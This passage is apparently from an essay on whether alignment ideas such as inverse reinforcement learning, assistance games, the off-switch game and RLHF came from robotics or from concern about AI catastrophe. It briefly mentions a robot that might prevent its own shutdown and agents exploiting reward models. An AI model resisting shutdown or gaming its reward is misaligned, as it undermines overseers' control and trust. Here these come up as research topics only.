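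She gave a different kind of reason in the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, an undated profile from her time as an associate professor. Asked why she cared about existential safety, she said she was highly sceptical that general AI would arrive soon, but worried that current methods don't let designers avoid negative side effects. Those effects, she said, could be catastrophic for society even with capable tools built for narrow purposes.

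This answer makes it harder to sort researchers by motive. When Dragan wrote the profile, she was concerned about harm on the scale of a society but did not fear superintelligent machines, so whether she had a "catastrophic-risk motivation" depends on which of these the term means. The answer is not evidence that either concern motivated her doctoral work on legible motion, which she had finished by 2015.

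Russell's concern is easier to date. When he proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he had models of human and animal behaviour in mind. In May 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and could also be the last. Two years later he co-wrote the CIRL paper, which opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that have the wrong purpose and that people can't interfere with. It also cites *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues return to Wiener at the end and argue against giving a machine any fixed purpose in advance.

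Russell worked on inverse reinforcement learning before he became concerned about catastrophe. That concern therefore didn't produce the method, but it probably helps explain how he used it in 2016.

### The founding of CHAI, and who moved

UC Berkeley announced the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, headed by Russell and with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The CIRL paper had been public since June, so the centre's launch did not prompt it, although the final version includes an acknowledgement of the centre's support.

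CHAI's influence on later work is easier to see. It gave people who worked on robot arms and people who worried about superintelligence a shared institution, and it affected how others classified the work. For example, CHAI announced the paper on physical corrections as the work of one of its co-principal investigators, which made a robotics paper part of an alignment centre's output without any change to its contents.

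The update rule for physical corrections has had little visible influence on alignment research, but some of the researchers went further into the field. Dragan, who helped develop the rule, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024, and Hadfield-Menell runs a research group on alignment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For a funder, these careers may matter as much as any algorithm.

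Anyone who counts only the researchers who ended up in AI safety will overestimate how often robotics leads there. After his doctorate on TAMER, Knox joined Cynthia Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab to work on educational robots that adapt to the people using them, according to Robohub's *Brad Knox*. He later returned to the theory of human feedback with the 2022 work on whether people judge outcomes or decisions. Losey, who shared lead authorship of the corrections paper with Bajcsy and had the same Open Philanthropy support, joined Virginia Tech's mechanical engineering department and continued to study physical interaction.

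### Can useful ideas arise without concern about catastrophe?

There is good evidence that some ideas useful for alignment came from people who weren't thinking about AI catastrophe. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes, and both Berkeley alignment papers in the table use their maximum-entropy method. Fern and colleagues wanted better software and household assistants, and their hidden-goal model is a special case of an assistance game. Neither group's stated aims suggest a concern about powerful AI.

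One objection is that the origins are less separate than they look. Five of the seven papers in the table have Dragan or her doctoral supervisor, Srinivasa, as an author, so they are closer to the work of one connected group than to five independent examples. Inverse reinforcement learning, which most of the methods build on, came from Russell, who later led the alignment effort at Berkeley. A reader could easily mistake one group's change of interests for a general tendency of robotics to produce alignment research.

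This objection limits how far anyone can generalise from the cases, but it doesn't refute the modest claim. Russell's motives in 2016 can't explain what he wrote in 1998, and the taxi and hidden-goal papers came from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State University, before Berkeley had an alignment centre.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for a funder, because the cases discussed here were included because they turned out to be relevant. Suppose that 2,000 robotics papers contain ten ideas that alignment researchers later use, and that 100 alignment papers contain another ten. Someone who traces the 20 ideas back to their sources will find that half came from robotics, but will miss that an alignment paper was 20 times as likely as a robotics paper to contain one.

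These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A fair test would take every paper from a robotics conference in, say, 2013 and count how many contributed to alignment over the next ten years, by a stricter standard than being cited.

Even a low rate might not matter if somebody else is paying. The NSF, the military and companies such as Intel funded robots for their own reasons, so the ideas cost alignment funders nothing. It may therefore be more useful to fund people who know both fields well enough to notice when a method for joystick control applies to a question about AI. CHAI did roughly this, intentionally or not.

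### Would someone else have defined the assistance game?

A stronger claim is that the alignment formulation itself, the assistance game, would have appeared without anyone worrying about catastrophe.

Most of the parts of the assistance game existed by 2015. One was the hidden-goal model. Javdani and colleagues also cite two systems from 2011 and 2012 in which an assistant in a cooperative computer game infers what the player is trying to do and helps. In 2012 Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes worked out how a teacher should choose the starting points of demonstrations to reduce a learner's uncertainty about the reward. In 2013 Ashutosh Nayyar and others showed how to turn a team problem into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, the step that turns an assistance game into a POMDP.

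| Part of the formulation | Where it first appears among these works |
|---|---|
| The person's goal is a hidden part of the state | Hidden-goal model, game assistants, Javdani and colleagues |
| The assistant has no reward except the person's | Hidden-goal model |
| A teacher chooses demonstrations to reveal a reward | Cakmak and Lopes |
| One coordinator can stand in for the whole team | Nayyar and others |
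| The person takes the robot's response into account | Future work in Javdani and colleagues |
| A shared reward gives the person a reason to teach | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
| The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone | "The Off-Switch Game" |

The shared-autonomy paper is the best evidence that the rest would have followed. Its authors already had a robot that was uncertain about a person's goal, and they proposed turning their model into a game because the model didn't account for users who adapt to the robot's help. Losey and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which other roboticists used game theory for physical interaction. Its robot learned only how stiffly to hold its path when someone pushed it, but the study shows that roboticists were bringing in game theory for their own reasons.

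One good reason to doubt that the work would have happened anyway is that closely related ideas can go uncombined for a long time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who knows things the employer doesn't. The title of a 1975 paper on the subject, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, also describes reward hacking. The economists' problem differs because an employee has her own desires, whereas a robot has only the objective it is given. It took about forty years for anyone to change that assumption, although for most of that time there were few capable robots to apply the idea to.

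Later work by shared-autonomy researchers also suggests that a different aim would have produced a different game. Nikolaidis and colleagues modelled how readily people adapt to a robot, and a 2018 paper by Min Chen and others modelled how much people trust it. Both let the robot consider how its actions will change the person's behaviour, which is natural if the goal is an efficient team. In an assistance game, the person's influence on the robot matters most, because the person acts to change what the robot believes. This isn't a clean test, since the CIRL paper was already out and may have made a second version of its game unnecessary.

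Of the two additions in the last rows of the table, a model in which teaching follows from a shared reward would probably have appeared within a few years anyway, because teaching matters to anyone who uses a robot and roboticists were already studying it. A model of a robot that might prevent its own shutdown was probably less likely to appear, because it is useful mainly to someone thinking about much more capable machines. The robot arms in these studies could not interfere with their own power supply, and an engineer who worries about an arm can fit an emergency stop.

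Dragan did suggest a more ordinary route to the question. Conn reports her saying that a robot stopping people from switching it off sounds remote, but that designers already write down one constraint when they mean something more general. Someone might have started from that everyday problem and arrived at shutdown. However, the people writing about shutdown before 2016, including Nate Soares and others, who published *Corrigibility* in 2015, were mostly worried about catastrophe already. If the Berkeley group hadn't analysed the off switch, other safety researchers would have been the most likely to do it, so we have no evidence here that the result would have arisen without a safety motive.

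### Did safety research only save time?

If someone else would have defined the assistance game, safety-motivated work may only have made the results arrive sooner. The time saved could have been short, since the CIRL paper came about a year after Javdani and colleagues proposed their game.

The history of learning from comparisons supports the same conclusion. Akrour's group and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had published the main ideas by 2012. Christiano and colleagues combined them with large neural networks in 2017, but deep reinforcement learning had only started to work well on Atari games around 2013 to 2015, so researchers hadn't overlooked the opportunity for long. Also in 2017, Sadigh and colleagues were learning driving preferences from comparisons, and Warnell and colleagues were connecting TAMER to a neural network. If the OpenAI and DeepMind team had done something else, a robotics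 group might well have trained a deep network on human comparisons by the end of the decade.

But the argument leaves out the follow-up work. After the CIRL paper, Carey asked what happens if a programmer gets the sign of a reward wrong, and others asked what a robot does once it has nothing left to learn from a person. A teleoperation lab with the same mathematics might have spent those years making the robot faster, and would have had little reason to ask whether a robot with a faulty model would resist shutdown. Safety motives affected which weaknesses people looked for, and so affected the content of the field as well as when it developed.

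The claim also can't be more certain than the claims it depends on. If there is a 70% chance that someone else would have defined the game within five years, and a 50% chance that the follow-up work would then have examined the same safety questions, the chance that safety research changed only the timing is 35%. The 70% and 50% are both guesses, and the 50% is harder to defend.

Saving three years would matter a great deal if capable AI systems arrive within a decade, because all the later work would start three years earlier too, but it would hardly matter if people have a century to solve the problem. Someone who expects powerful AI soon should therefore value the same acceleration more than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about the history.

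### When arriving sooner could do harm

People disagree about whether it was good that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arrived sooner. The method makes language models easier to control, but also more useful and more profitable. If profits attract money and competitors, safety researchers who develop such a method may speed up the AI development they are worried about.

Christiano defended his work against this charge in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people can't judge for themselves. He thought the work had little effect on the pace of AI. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that as it became more important,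 it also became more certain that companies would have developed it anyway. He added that holding back such methods could make progress more abrupt later, when people discovered what their models could already do.

Some readers disagreed, pointing to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF and released two months earlier. Its success had set off a rush of investment and competition. Christiano replied that a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect.

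The evidence is mixed on whether ChatGPT would have caught on without RLHF. In OpenAI's own 2022 study of instruction-following models, evaluators preferred models trained with RLHF to models of the same size that had only learned to imitate example answers, which suggests the two methods aren't interchangeable. But the study doesn't show that the public would have ignored the weaker version, because most of ChatGPT's users had never tried anything similar to compare it with.

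The argument that RLHF was coming anyway applies to both the harm and the benefit of developing it early, so judgments of both have to assume the same gap. If Christiano and his colleagues brought it forward by only a few months, they did little to speed up AI, but they also gave safety researchers only a few extra months with the method. If they brought it forward by several years, both effects were large.

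A defender can still point to a benefit that doesn't depend on when the method was developed. Its developers were worried about alignment, so they were among the first to study how it fails, and the 2017 paper already described agents that exploited gaps in the reward model. A company interested only in a better product would have met the same failures but might have had less reason to publish them. How much the early publication was worth depends on what such a company would have kept to itself, which can't be determined from the published record.
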